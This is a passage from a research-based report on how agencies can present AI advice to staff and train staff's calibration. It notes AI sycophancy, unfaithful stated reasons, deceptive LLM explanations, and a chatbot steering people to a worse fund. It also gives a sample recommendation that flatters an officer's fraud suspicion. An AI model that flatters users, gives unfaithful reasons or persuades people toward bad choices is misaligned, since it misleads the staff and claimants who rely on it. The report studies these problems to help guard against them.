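The newest version of the paper concludes that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, "despite inducing higher compliance" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Lane and colleagues measured quality by comparing each decision with an independent expert panel's. Reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject, even when it was wrong, so they turned down more submissions that the panel would have advanced. Evaluators also made fewer "productive overrides", in which they spot and overrule a wrong recommendation.

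*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time, whether or not its recommendation came with reasons. Evaluators who saw no recommendation reached the AI's answer 54% of the time. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from the recommendation itself. Since agreement was so similar with and without reasons, the reasons probably affected which recommendations people followed more than how many.

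The paper's conclusions have changed since the 2024 draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, which reported more on what evaluators did than on whether they were right. Evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. Reasons made them follow the AI 12 points more often on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on factual ones. Evaluators who clicked more when the AI advised failure on factual grounds also overrode it more, especially when they saw reasons, and the draft interpreted this as a sign of scrutiny. The 2025 version concluded that both kinds of recommendation led to better decisions than unaided screening, but that giving reasons increased compliance without improving quality. In the 2026 version, only recommendations without reasons improve decisions.

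All three versions describe the same experiment, so the harsher conclusion comes from new analysis rather than new evidence. The finding that giving reasons raises compliance appears in every version. The claim that reasons cancel the benefit of a recommendation is newer and deserves more caution, particularly because the experiment used only 48 submissions and its benchmark depends on a few experts' opinions of early-stage ideas.

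According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that written reasons might suit fraud detection or compliance work, where an organisation may want cautious staff. A benefits agency should be careful with this suggestion. Refusing a claimant may look cautious to the agency, but if the claimant is honest, refusal is the more harmful error.

### Neutral and persuasive explanations

If reasons work by persuading, more persuasive wording should have a larger effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people online. Some predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and others predicted whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.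 A quarter of participants got no explanation, and the rest got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The persuasive style had a similar effect, but it fell just short of significance. The extreme style may have put some people off. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to raise reliance and lower accuracy.

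In an analysis that was not planned in advance, reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones in some conditions. This suggests that the explanations did not help people recognise errors. But the study cannot rule out a small gain in accuracy. By the formula above, a 5-point rise in reliance on both right and wrong predictions would have improved accuracy by about 2 points. With 80 people per group and 20 decisions each, chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

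The explanations had little chance to help because every relevant fact was already in a short table. An officer with a 60-page file could gain more from an explanation that points to a contradiction on page 47. On the other hand, participants had a chance to notice misleading explanations because they learned the right answer after each decision, which office staff seldom do.

The result fits the older evidence. Buçinca and colleagues observed in 2021 that explainable systems had done little to reduce over-reliance. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that explanations listing rules or the factors behind a prediction often added nothing beyond the prediction alone. They also mention an exception from 2024, where explanations improved decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival.

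Explanations can fail even when people like them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of the AI's scheduling advice but did not accept significantly more of the advice or feel significantly more confident. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. Reading the explanation seems to have replaced some of their own checking.

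Explanations can also make people more sceptical without making them more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others task-relevant factors. People who saw gender highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI, because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw the task-relevant factors.

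### Telling people where the AI does well

Information about the AI's performance has a more direct link to the choice that staff face, which is whether to follow it this time. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to predict whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000. One group had no AI. The other groups saw predictions from a model with 80% accuracy, in one of four forms:

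- the prediction alone
- the prediction, after an introduction that explained the 80% figure
- the prediction with the model's confidence in it
- the prediction with the model's accuracy on similar people, next to the 80% overall figure

The researchers produced the last kind of information by training a second model to predict where the first would be wrong. The second model was a decision tree, which sorts people into groups through a series of simple questions. Participants then saw how often the first model had been right about people in the same group.

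Any information about the AI's performance led to better decisions than none. The AI's confidence figure and its accuracy on similar people also both helped participants tell when to follow it. The accuracy figure appeared to work slightly better. It may be easier to understand, since it describes what happened in other cases and people often struggle with probabilities.

The researchers deliberately made some of the figures misleading. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 people in the main task. For four of these errors the figure was below 80%, which gave participants some warning, and for the other four it was too high. Someone who overruled the AI only on the four errors with a warning would have been right 36 times, compared with 32 times for someone who always followed it.

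An agency's gain would depend on what share of its AI's errors come with such a warning. Behzad and colleagues set that share at half when they selected the cases. Their second model was only 66% accurate at distinguishing the first model's errors from its correct predictions, so it would often give false warnings or miss errors. They also selected cases in which the two kinds of figure pointed the same way, so the experiment provides little evidence about which one to trust when they conflict.

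Still, this is the most promising kind of transparency for an agency that has reliable data on outcomes. The agency can calculate the figures from its own cases without asking a language model to explain anything. The display can be simple, since the fact-checkers did as well with three signals as with exact probabilities.

### Why a fluent rationale can mislead

When a colleague writes a careful page of reasons for paying or refusing a claim, the effort suggests that they have read the file. People probably infer the same from a page written by AI, but a language model can argue for the wrong decision as easily and fluently as for the right one.

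Two studies that Marusich and colleagues cite support this concern. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its explanations. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

The AI's stated reasons may also not be what researchers call faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the answer. Lane and colleagues point out in their 2024 draft that GPT-4 produces its reasons by the same process of text prediction as its recommendation, so the reasons are a plausible justification and do not reveal the model's inner workings.

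*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measured faithfulness in eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families by comparing the three factors each model named as most important with the factors that measurably influenced its output most. It used two measures of influence: necessity, the extent to which the output changes without the factor, and sufficiency, the extent to which the factor produces the output by itself. In a task about advisor recommendations, the factors that models cited most often were largely those with the most influence. In a task about monitoring prompts, the risk category they cited most often was not the most influential by either measure.

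An unfaithful reason can lead an officer to check the wrong thing. Suppose an AI recommends refusal and gives a high rent as the reason, but the claimant's postcode determined its answer. The officer confirms that the rent is high and refuses the request without looking at the postcode. A faithful reason can still be a bad one. If the AI had named the postcode, the officer would still have to decide whether it is relevant. Faithfulness matters most for finding faults in the model, while the officer mainly needs to know whether the stated facts are true and justify the decision.

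Some systems display a long record of the steps they took. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such records with language models as the reviewers, across 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks where the evidence that would expose an error was always visible. The records did not make the reviewers miss more errors, but they led some of them to reject correct work with confidence. The reviewers became stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. People may react differently, so an agency that shows its staff these records should count how much correct work the staff reject as well as how many errors they miss.

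### Evidence that staff can check

A bank statement's figures don't change if the AI misreads them, so checking the statement can reveal an error that the AI's rationale would hide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studied how 208 crowdworkers used such evidence when checking facts. They saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or only a numerical uncertainty figure, and all could open the documents the AI had used. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use the explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents. This does not show that opening documents makes people more independent, since people who already distrust the AI have more reason to open them.

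Staff are also more likely to check if checking is easy. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023) reports that changing the mental effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation could reduce over-reliance. This is a reason for an agency to link each factual statement to the exact passage that supports it. An officer can compare two figures in a few seconds but may not search a long file to test a general impression.

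Evidence can mislead too. In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues were more often right, but a good quotation could also support a wrong answer. The AI chooses which passages to show, and an officer who reads only those will miss whatever it left out. The display should include evidence against the recommendation and list any missing documents. Staff should still read some files in full, because the AI can overlook a page when it makes the recommendation and overlook it again when it searches for evidence against it.

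### Keeping reasons for audit, appeal and learning

An agency still needs reasons. Claimants need them to appeal, the law may require an explanation, and auditors need to know which factors the system uses. Staff may also learn from an explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which written narratives greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not affect whether people agreed with the model.

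*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, where someone merely signs off, from substantive review, where they question the evidence and reasoning. For substantive review, they need evidence, information about uncertainty, citations and clear criteria. The framework warns that review tends to become ceremonial when staff are overloaded or the AI's output is fluent. A written rationale can therefore support substantive review but also make ceremonial review more tempting.

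Most of these uses come after the first decision, so an agency can keep the reasons without showing them at the start:

1. The system assesses the case and stores its recommendation, confidence, reasons and evidence.
2. An officer reads the file, with links to the relevant evidence, and records a decision and their own reasons for it. If the agency uses an AI-first order, the officer also sees the bare recommendation.
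3. The system reveals its stored reasons. The officer can change the decision but has to note why.
4. The claimant receives the reasons for the final decision. Auditors and appeal bodies can read both sets.

The system should store its reasons when it makes the recommendation. If it writes them only after a claimant appeals, it may produce a better argument for a decision already made. The letter to the claimant should give the agency's actual grounds for the decision. If the officer refused because a tenancy agreement was missing, a paragraph from the AI about high rent would mislead the claimant, who could then appeal on the wrong point. If the officer simply followed the AI, the letter should not present the officer's agreement as a separate reason.

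A drawback of this design is that a recommendation alone can hide an obvious mistake, such as confusion between two claimants with the same name, that a rationale would sometimes reveal. The third step gives the officer a chance to notice the mistake, but people who have already decided may pay little attention, as the veterinary radiologists did. An agency without time for a second look at every case could reserve it for disagreements and refusals.

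### Agreement and pressure

Staff who can talk to an AI also have to interpret its behaviour as an adviser. A common worry is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. An AI's agreement can also mislead staff when it is not sycophantic.

Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ* describes MIT researchers' work on this problem, which was announced in November 2026. People can count the same information twice, first as part of their own knowledge and again when the AI repeats it. For example, a radiologist with a wrong diagnosis might take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and stop looking for more evidence.

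Suppose an officer starts out thinking fraud and honesty are equally likely, then reads a bank statement that makes fraud seem four times as likely as honesty, a probability of 80%. The AI reads the same statement and also arrives at 80%. If the two had separate evidence of this strength, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. Because they read the same statement, the odds are still 4 to 1, and an officer who treats the AI's answer as new evidence will be too confident that there was fraud.

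According to the MIT researchers' framework, a large overlap that users ignore can make the pair do worse than either party alone. But when the researchers applied the framework to people's answers to physics, maths and ethical questions, AI assistance improved accuracy overall. Matching people's trust to the AI's ability was associated with a further gain of 2.6 percentage points.

Recording the AI's assessment before the officer gives a view is difficult in a conversation, because a question such as "this looks like fraud, doesn't it?" already reveals that view. An agency can at least keep the AI's first assessment on the screen. If the assessment changes, the system should show which new fact or document led to the change. If the officer has only repeated an objection, the system would have no new fact to show, and it would be clear that the AI had given way to pressure.

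### Persuasion and the willingness to say "I don't know"

People can be just as willing to defer to an AI. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

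The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants believed a bank had provided it and knew that the bank had an interest in their choice. A label that discloses who runs an AI system may therefore do little to protect people from bad advice. An agency that wants staff to resist such advice has to limit what the system argues for, or give staff an easy way to check the argument.

An AI can also discourage people from admitting that they do not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. These were about minor visual details in films, according to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the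 questions, while people who could ask it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Across the experiments, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time. People with access to AI were right only 9.2% of the time, yet they were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people more careful, but those with AI still declined to answer much less often than those without it. The effect also appeared when people saw the AI's advice without asking for it.

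The low accuracy results from how the researchers chose the questions, so it does not show how harmful AI advice is in general. The drop in "don't know" answers is more relevant to agencies. In a benefits office, the equivalent of answering "don't know" is to postpone a decision and ask for another document, which is often the best response to an incomplete file. If the AI always recommends paying or refusing, staff may forget about that option. The system should be able to recommend waiting, and should name the missing information. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that expressed uncertainty, so we do not know how much this would help.

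### When the AI should disagree

The Solve researchers suggest several ways to encourage disagreement, according to Okoone. The system could present reasons for and against a proposal, disclose its uncertainty when that uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, or explicitly invite people to challenge it. These are ideas for further tests, not results of the experiment.

An agency should distinguish arguments that the system always provides from real disagreement. If every file comes with an argument against the officer's decision, its presence is not evidence that the decision is wrong, though reading it may remind the officer of something they missed. A warning that the AI reached a different answer is more informative, provided the AI is right often enough when it disagrees.

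In the benefits officer example, the AI was right in 15 of the 25 cases where it and the officer disagreed. If it interrupted the officer each time, it would be wrong two times out of five, and the officer might soon stop reading the warnings. The agency could have the system interrupt only when its record on similar disagreements is good, and list the others for occasional review. Each warning should identify the fact on which the two differ, so that the officer can check it without having to argue with the AI.

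### One recommendation, written badly and well

Imagine that a claimant asks for an advance and the rent on the form does not match an older bank statement. An officer has told the AI that the request looks suspicious. A bad recommendation might read:

> I have carefully reviewed this request and agree with your concerns. The claimant's circumstances show several inconsistencies typical of fraud, including an unusually high rent and a recent change of address. Together, these strongly indicate that you should refuse the advance.

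The officer cannot tell from this how likely fraud is or which documents to check, even though it sounds thorough. The opening sentence presents agreement as support for the officer's suspicion. The recommendation treats the change of address as a further sign of fraud, although the move could explain the difference in rent.

A better version would be:

> The suggested next step is to ask for the new tenancy agreement before deciding, because no document shows the new rent. The estimated chance of fraud is 30%, based on a random sample of 200 requests with a similar mismatch, which staff fully checked and found fraud in 60. The evidence for fraud is that the form gives a monthly rent of £650 (page 2), but the bank statement shows £450 (page 5). The evidence against is that the claimant moved on 3 March (page 3), and the bank statement ends on 28 February. The system made this assessment before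 it received your comments.

The officer can check the figures and dates on three pages and can see that the bank statement has no information about the new rent. The random sample avoids the problem of selective labels. The last line shows that the officer's suspicion did not affect the estimate. Any longer rationale is kept in the stored record, and the officer sees it only after making a first decision.

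The estimate also shows why the bad version gives harmful advice. If a wrongful refusal does five times the harm of a wrongful payment, refusing at once has an expected harm of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 units, compared with 0.3 for paying at once. The officer should pay if the tenancy agreement cannot arrive before the claimant needs the money.

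## Training people with calibration feedback

However well an AI system presents its advice, staff still have to weigh it against their own view. The fact-checkers did this badly, mainly because they were too sure of their own answers. Office staff may never notice the same mistake in themselves, because they seldom learn how their cases turned out. An agency could give them three kinds of feedback:

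- **Results.** The claimant whose request you refused on 4 May was honest.
- **Their own confidence.** Of the requests on which you were 90% sure, you were right on 70%.
- **The AI's record by type of case.** The AI is right on 85% of all requests, but on only 72% of those from self-employed people.

Officers learn something about a type of request from each result, but to find out that they are usually too confident, they would have to keep a tally of their confidence and results. Calibration feedback gives them that tally. They also need their own record to make use of the AI's, which shows where its advice is weak. An officer who is right on 80% of requests from self-employed people should trust their own judgment over the AI's on those requests, but one who is right on only 65% should not.

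### Putting a number on overconfidence

The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate someone's stated probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an officer is 90% sure on each of 50 cases and right on 35. Each right answer adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 12.5, and dividing by 50 gives a score of 0.25. The officer would have scored the same by stating 50% every time. If they had stated 70%, their actual accuracy, they would have scored 0.21 with the same 35 right answers.

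This matters when someone combines the officer's view with the AI's. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false at first, and the AI and the officer have independent information about it. The AI gives an 80% chance that it is true, or odds of 4 to 1. The officer is 70% sure that it is false, or odds of 3 to 7 for "true". Multiplying the odds gives 12 to 7, or a 63% chance that the statement is true. If the officer instead claims to be 90% sure, the combined odds become 4 to 9, or 31%, and the joint answer changes to "false". If the officer's real accuracy is still 70%, "true" is right in 63% of such cases, so the exaggeration cuts the pair's accuracy on them from 63% to 37%.

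With even odds at the start, this method always sides with whoever is more confident, so underconfidence can also lead to wrong decisions. A person who is right 85% of the time but claims only 75% will lose to an AI that claims 80%, even though the person's answer should have prevailed.

People seem to follow a similar rule without doing the arithmetic. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 participants at first disagreed with an AI. They adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% of the time when it was at the highest. The sample is small and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, but the quiz teams behaved the same way.

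### Feedback on results

The clearest evidence for giving people their results comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers made the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much participants still trusted the model.

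Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, participants followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48% of the time, so even after talking at length they did not notice that one model was always wrong.

Trust started high and fell when people saw errors. In the last experiment, people also followed language models more often than human advisers (83% versus 65%). An agency should therefore expect feedback to lower excessive trust more often than it raises insufficient trust, at least among staff who start without a firm view of the system.

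The difference between a model that is always right and one that is always wrong is much larger than any an office will encounter. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the model that had always been right changed people's confidence significantly more than the one that had been right half the time, but it did not persuade them significantly more often. An AI with 70% accuracy also has a one-in-six chance of getting five cases in a row right, so staff cannot tell from a few results that it is weaker on one type of case. The agency has to track its accuracy on each type.

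### Correcting people's confidence

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of correcting people's confidence in their own answers. In one experiment, 241 people predicted from a short profile whether someone had a high income, with no AI involved. One group had to think of reasons why they might be wrong before stating their confidence. A second group bet coins on their answers. A third group completed 20 practice cases with feedback beforehand, and a control group simply answered.

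After each practice case, participants saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or about right. At the end of practice, they saw their overall accuracy beside their average confidence, and a chart comparing the two at five levels of confidence. They then did the main task without feedback.

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The officer who claimed 90% and was right on 70% would have a gap of 20 points. Feedback and searching for counterarguments both narrowed the gap, but betting did not. Searching for counterarguments was more tiring. The control group had the worst calibration, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and counterargument groups rated theirs, so an agency cannot find out who needs training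 by asking people how well calibrated they are.

To test the feedback session, a further experiment had 117 participants work with an AI, 57 of them after the session and 60 without it. For each case, participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 75% of the time.

People who had received calibration feedback were better calibrated and more accurate, and they more often chose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. They rejected fewer correct AI answers but accepted wrong ones about as often as before. When the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, they made more errors than people without the training, because the more confident answer was then the wrong one. Calibrating staff therefore helps only if the AI's confidence is also informative.

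These results are weaker evidence for calibration feedback than they appear, because the feedback group had also seen 20 extra cases with the right answers and may simply have become better at predicting incomes. Its members were right on 78% of cases before seeing the AI's advice, which already made them more accurate than the AI, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. Ma and colleagues also used the older measure of under-reliance, which can fall just because people get more first answers right. Accuracy did not change significantly in cases where the person and the AI disagreed. To separate the effects of practice and calibration feedback, an experiment would need a group that sees the same 20 cases and answers without any information about its members' confidence.

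The whole study took about 20 minutes, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last a week. Another study gives reason to expect it to fade. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. This affected their calibration, because their confidence could change without any change in their ability. Showing them the right answers as they worked reduced the shift but did not prevent it.

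An agency that trains its staff once and then gives them an AI that usually claims 95% confidence may undo the training. The agency should ask staff for their own confidence before they see the AI's, and check their calibration again after they have worked with the AI for a while.

### Knowing which answers are wrong

An officer who is right on 70 of 100 cases and states 70% every time is calibrated, but their stated confidence does not show which 30 cases to check. A colleague with the same accuracy might state 90% on half the cases and get 45 of those right, and state 50% on the other half and get 25 right. Both are calibrated, but the colleague's Brier score is 0.17 instead of 0.21, and the agency can see that a second reader would help most on the cases marked 50%.

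Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This chance is 50% for the first officer and 74% for the colleague.

The difference matters for training because an agency can correct poor calibration without training. If an officer who reports 90% confidence has reliably been right 70% of the time, the agency can read 90% as 70%. No conversion helps if the officer is equally confident in right and wrong answers. The feedback that Ma and colleagues studied may not have taught people to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. It brought average confidence closer to average accuracy, but did not significantly reduce the shares of answers that were confidently wrong or hesitantly right.

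The best experimental evidence on sensitivity concerns the AI's confidence rather than the person's. It comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper by Li and Steyvers (not the study of AI step records with the same main title). Each of 110 participants worked with one of five AIs to judge which of four colours had the most dots in a moving picture. In each of 100 trials, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, and then learned the right answer.

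| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's first answers | People's final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate AI helped people as much as any other, because its confidence level almost always indicated when it was wrong. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right about 81% of the time by following it when it was confident and keeping their own answer otherwise. They came close, perhaps because they had 100 results from which to learn what the AI's confidence meant. An agency choosing between two models should therefore compare their sensitivity as well as their accuracy.

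### Combining two calibrated judges

Even if training worked perfectly and the officer and the AI were both calibrated, their joint estimate might not be. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove this for two common ways of combining a person's answer with a model's probability. They start from the idea that calibration always depends on how cases are grouped. The AI may group requests by income and address, while the officer also groups them by whether the claimant sounded evasive on the phone.

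Suppose the AI gives a 50% chance of fraud to a large set of requests. Half of these come from evasive claimants, of whom 80% are fraudulent, and half from others, of whom 20% are. The officer senses the difference but has to answer yes or no, and says "fraud" for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Of the requests the officer calls fraud, 68% are fraudulent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so a system that combines the two answers will display 68% for all of them. That figure is correct on average, but it is too low for evasive claimants and too high for the others, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't convey the difference the officer sensed.

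In a simulation by Nalisnick and colleagues, the combined estimate was perfectly calibrated for the AI's groups of cases. For the person's groups, it was off by an average of 9 percentage points when the person and the AI had overlapping information and 14 points when their information was independent. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest asking the person more than once or calibrating the model for the person's groups as well. Asking officers for a probability instead of a yes or no could also preserve information, but only if their probabilities can be trusted, which is a good reason to train them.

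One of the two methods multiplies odds, as in the example of the AI at 80% and the person at 70%, so it too counts shared evidence twice. When the researchers applied it to people's classifications of photographs, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combined estimate. In a test on skin lesions, where the simulated human saw only the patient's details and the model saw only the image, a better-calibrated model gave better combined estimates. An agency should therefore be wary of this method when the officer and the AI read the same file.

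Sending each case to either the person or the AI avoids this problem, because only one of them decides. But assigning cases well requires knowing which ones each handles better. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of a certain type of request, while the officer is right on 95% when the claimant has phoned and 60% otherwise. Half of the claimants phone. A rule without data on the calls can use only the officer's average of 77.5%, so it sends the officer every request. With that data, the rule would send the officer only the requests from claimants who had phoned, and 85% of the decisions would be right. Logging the calls would fix this case. But the more an officer relies on impressions that nobody records, the harder it is for any rule to identify the cases the officer should decide. Nalisnick and colleagues consider combining the two answers more suitable in such situations.

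The proofs assume that both judges are calibrated to begin with, and the experiments partly use simulated humans. The practical point is still sound. An agency has to check three sets of figures against known answers:

1. The probabilities that staff state, and those that the AI states.
2. The combined probability, including within groups that staff recognise but the AI does not.
3. The assignment rule's estimates of how accurate staff are on each type of case.

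Correcting the first set does not correct the other two. A new model or a change in staff or case mix can make all three outdated.

### A required routine at a retailer

An agency might skip the measurement and simply tell staff how to work with the AI. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who worked in pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company, with help from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call, then have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

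The pairs with the required routine scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. They were also less likely to produce a document (71 of 97 pairs, compared with 93 of 97).

One reason is that many pairs could not carry out the routine. Among the 62 that submitted a document and reported how they had worked, 23 never managed to meet and 17 met but used Copilot separately. The 22 that followed the routine still averaged 12.5, while the unstructured pairs with similar information averaged 17.2. Copilot also had to write from a transcript, without the employees' knowledge of the company.

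The size of the gap is uncertain. The unstructured pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so tiredness or technical problems could explain part of it. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness alone would need an unusually large effect to explain the gap, but they cannot rule out other differences between the sessions. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher scores, and adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Even under the most favourable assumption about the missing documents, the routine lowered scores.

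The second intervention was meant to change how people thought about the AI. The employees who had followed the routine learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and practised refining its answers over several requests. The others had ordinary training in Copilot's features. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about AI at the company. The responses scored an average of 18.1 out of 20 after the new training and 17.3 after the ordinary training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

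More than two-thirds of the documents received full marks, which left little room for scores to improve. After seeing this, the researchers compared the share of documents with full marks, which was 77% with the new training and 62% without it. But only 45% of the group assigned the new training handed in a document, compared with 63% of the other group. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 35% earned full marks with the new training and 39% without it. The group with the new training also became more willing to experiment with AI, but it had started from a lower level after the frustrating first task, so its members may only have been recovering.

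Neither intervention gave employees information about their own accuracy or Copilot's, so the experiment does not test calibration feedback. It does show how much harm a well-meant routine can do if it requires two people to be available at once. A feedback session that each officer can complete alone avoids that risk, but an agency should still try it on a small group first.

### A feedback schedule for slow outcomes

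Quiz players got better at choosing between AIs, but they learned each answer within seconds. A benefits agency may wait a year to learn whether a claim was honest, and a lender may wait longer to see whether a borrower repays, so such institutions have to create their own feedback. The schedule proposed below is based on the experiments above, but none of them tested it as a whole.

| When | What staff do | What they learn |
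|---|---|---|
| Before using the AI | Judge 20 closed cases alone and state their confidence | The right answer after each case, then a summary of their confidence and accuracy |
| Every week | Judge two closed cases hidden among their normal work | The right answer, once they have submitted a decision |
| Every month | Submit a few recent decisions, chosen at random, to an expert panel | The panel's answer and reasons |
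| Every three months | Read a report on the AI | Its accuracy and confidence by type of case |
| Every six months | Read a report on their own judgments | Their accuracy at each level of confidence, and who was right when they disagreed with the AI |

The agency must know the correct answers to the hidden, or seeded, cases. To avoid the problem of selective labels, it should take these cases from a random sample that it has checked in full. Fraud should be about as common among them as in normal work. If half of the seeded cases are fraudulent but only 5% of normal cases are, officers will learn from the feedback to suspect honest people. The software must stop a decision on a seeded case from triggering a payment or a letter.

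Officers should judge some of the seeded cases without the AI. The agency can then measure their confidence without the AI's figure influencing it, and may notice early if they are losing skill. In other seeded cases, the agency should show officers the AI's real advice, including its mistakes. It should not add extra mistakes to make the test harder, because officers would then learn to distrust the AI too much.

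Expert panels can cover recent cases that have no outcomes yet, such as those under new benefit rules. Three experts should judge each file separately, without seeing the officer's answer or the AI's. If they all agree, the officer can treat their answer as a provisional result. If they disagree, the officer should learn that too, since it suggests that high confidence was unjustified. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, so the agency should compare the panel's answers with the real outcomes when they arrive.

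Reports on individual officers are less frequent because they need enough cases to be reliable. An officer who is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting three or more out of ten cases wrong. With 15 wrong out of 50, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation. At two seeded cases a week, an officer takes about six months to reach 50 cases, and longer to reach 50 judged with the same level of confidence. The first set of 20 cases can reveal only severe overconfidence.

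The agency can measure the AI's record without this wait by running the system on all its closed cases at once, as long as they were not part of the system's training data. It should repeat this whenever the supplier changes the model, and give staff the new figures before they start using the new version.

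## Assigning authority and responsibility

An officer who has learned from feedback that the AI is weak on self-employed claimants can use that knowledge only if the rules let them overrule the AI. An agency should therefore put in writing who may overrule whom, when staff must give reasons, who answers for an error and how a claimant can appeal. Otherwise staff will infer the rules from their managers' complaints. The table gives one possible set of rules for a benefits agency.

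| Matter | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Overruling the AI | Any trained officer may do so without asking a supervisor |
| Overruling an officer | A second officer or a supervisor may do so after reading the file |
| Stopping the system | A named manager may do so at once, and any officer may request it |
| Giving reasons | Officers explain every refusal, and every final answer where they and the AI first disagreed |
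| Answering for errors | Whoever approved the model answers for its recurring faults, and officers for mistakes they had the time, information and power to find |
| Appeals | A new person reads the file without the AI's answer and can replace the decision |

The second rule prevents the AI from overruling an officer by itself. Such an override could happen by accident, for example if payment software blocks any request with a high score after an officer has approved it.

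Where wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful payments, the agency could also let one officer approve a payment that the AI recommends refusing, but require two officers to refuse a payment that it recommends approving.

### Reasons for agreeing and disagreeing

An agency worried about careless overrides may ask for written reasons only when an officer departs from the AI's recommendation. This makes agreement the easier choice. Suppose an officer would spend up to B minutes to get a case right, and writing reasons takes k minutes. If the officer thinks the AI is wrong with probability q, overruling it is worth q × B − k to them, and following it is worth (1 − q) × B. They will overrule it only if:

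q > 1/2 + k / (2B)

With B at 30 minutes and k at 12, the threshold is 0.7, so the officer will follow advice they think is 60% likely to be wrong. If both choices require equally long reasons, k cancels out and the threshold returns to 0.5.

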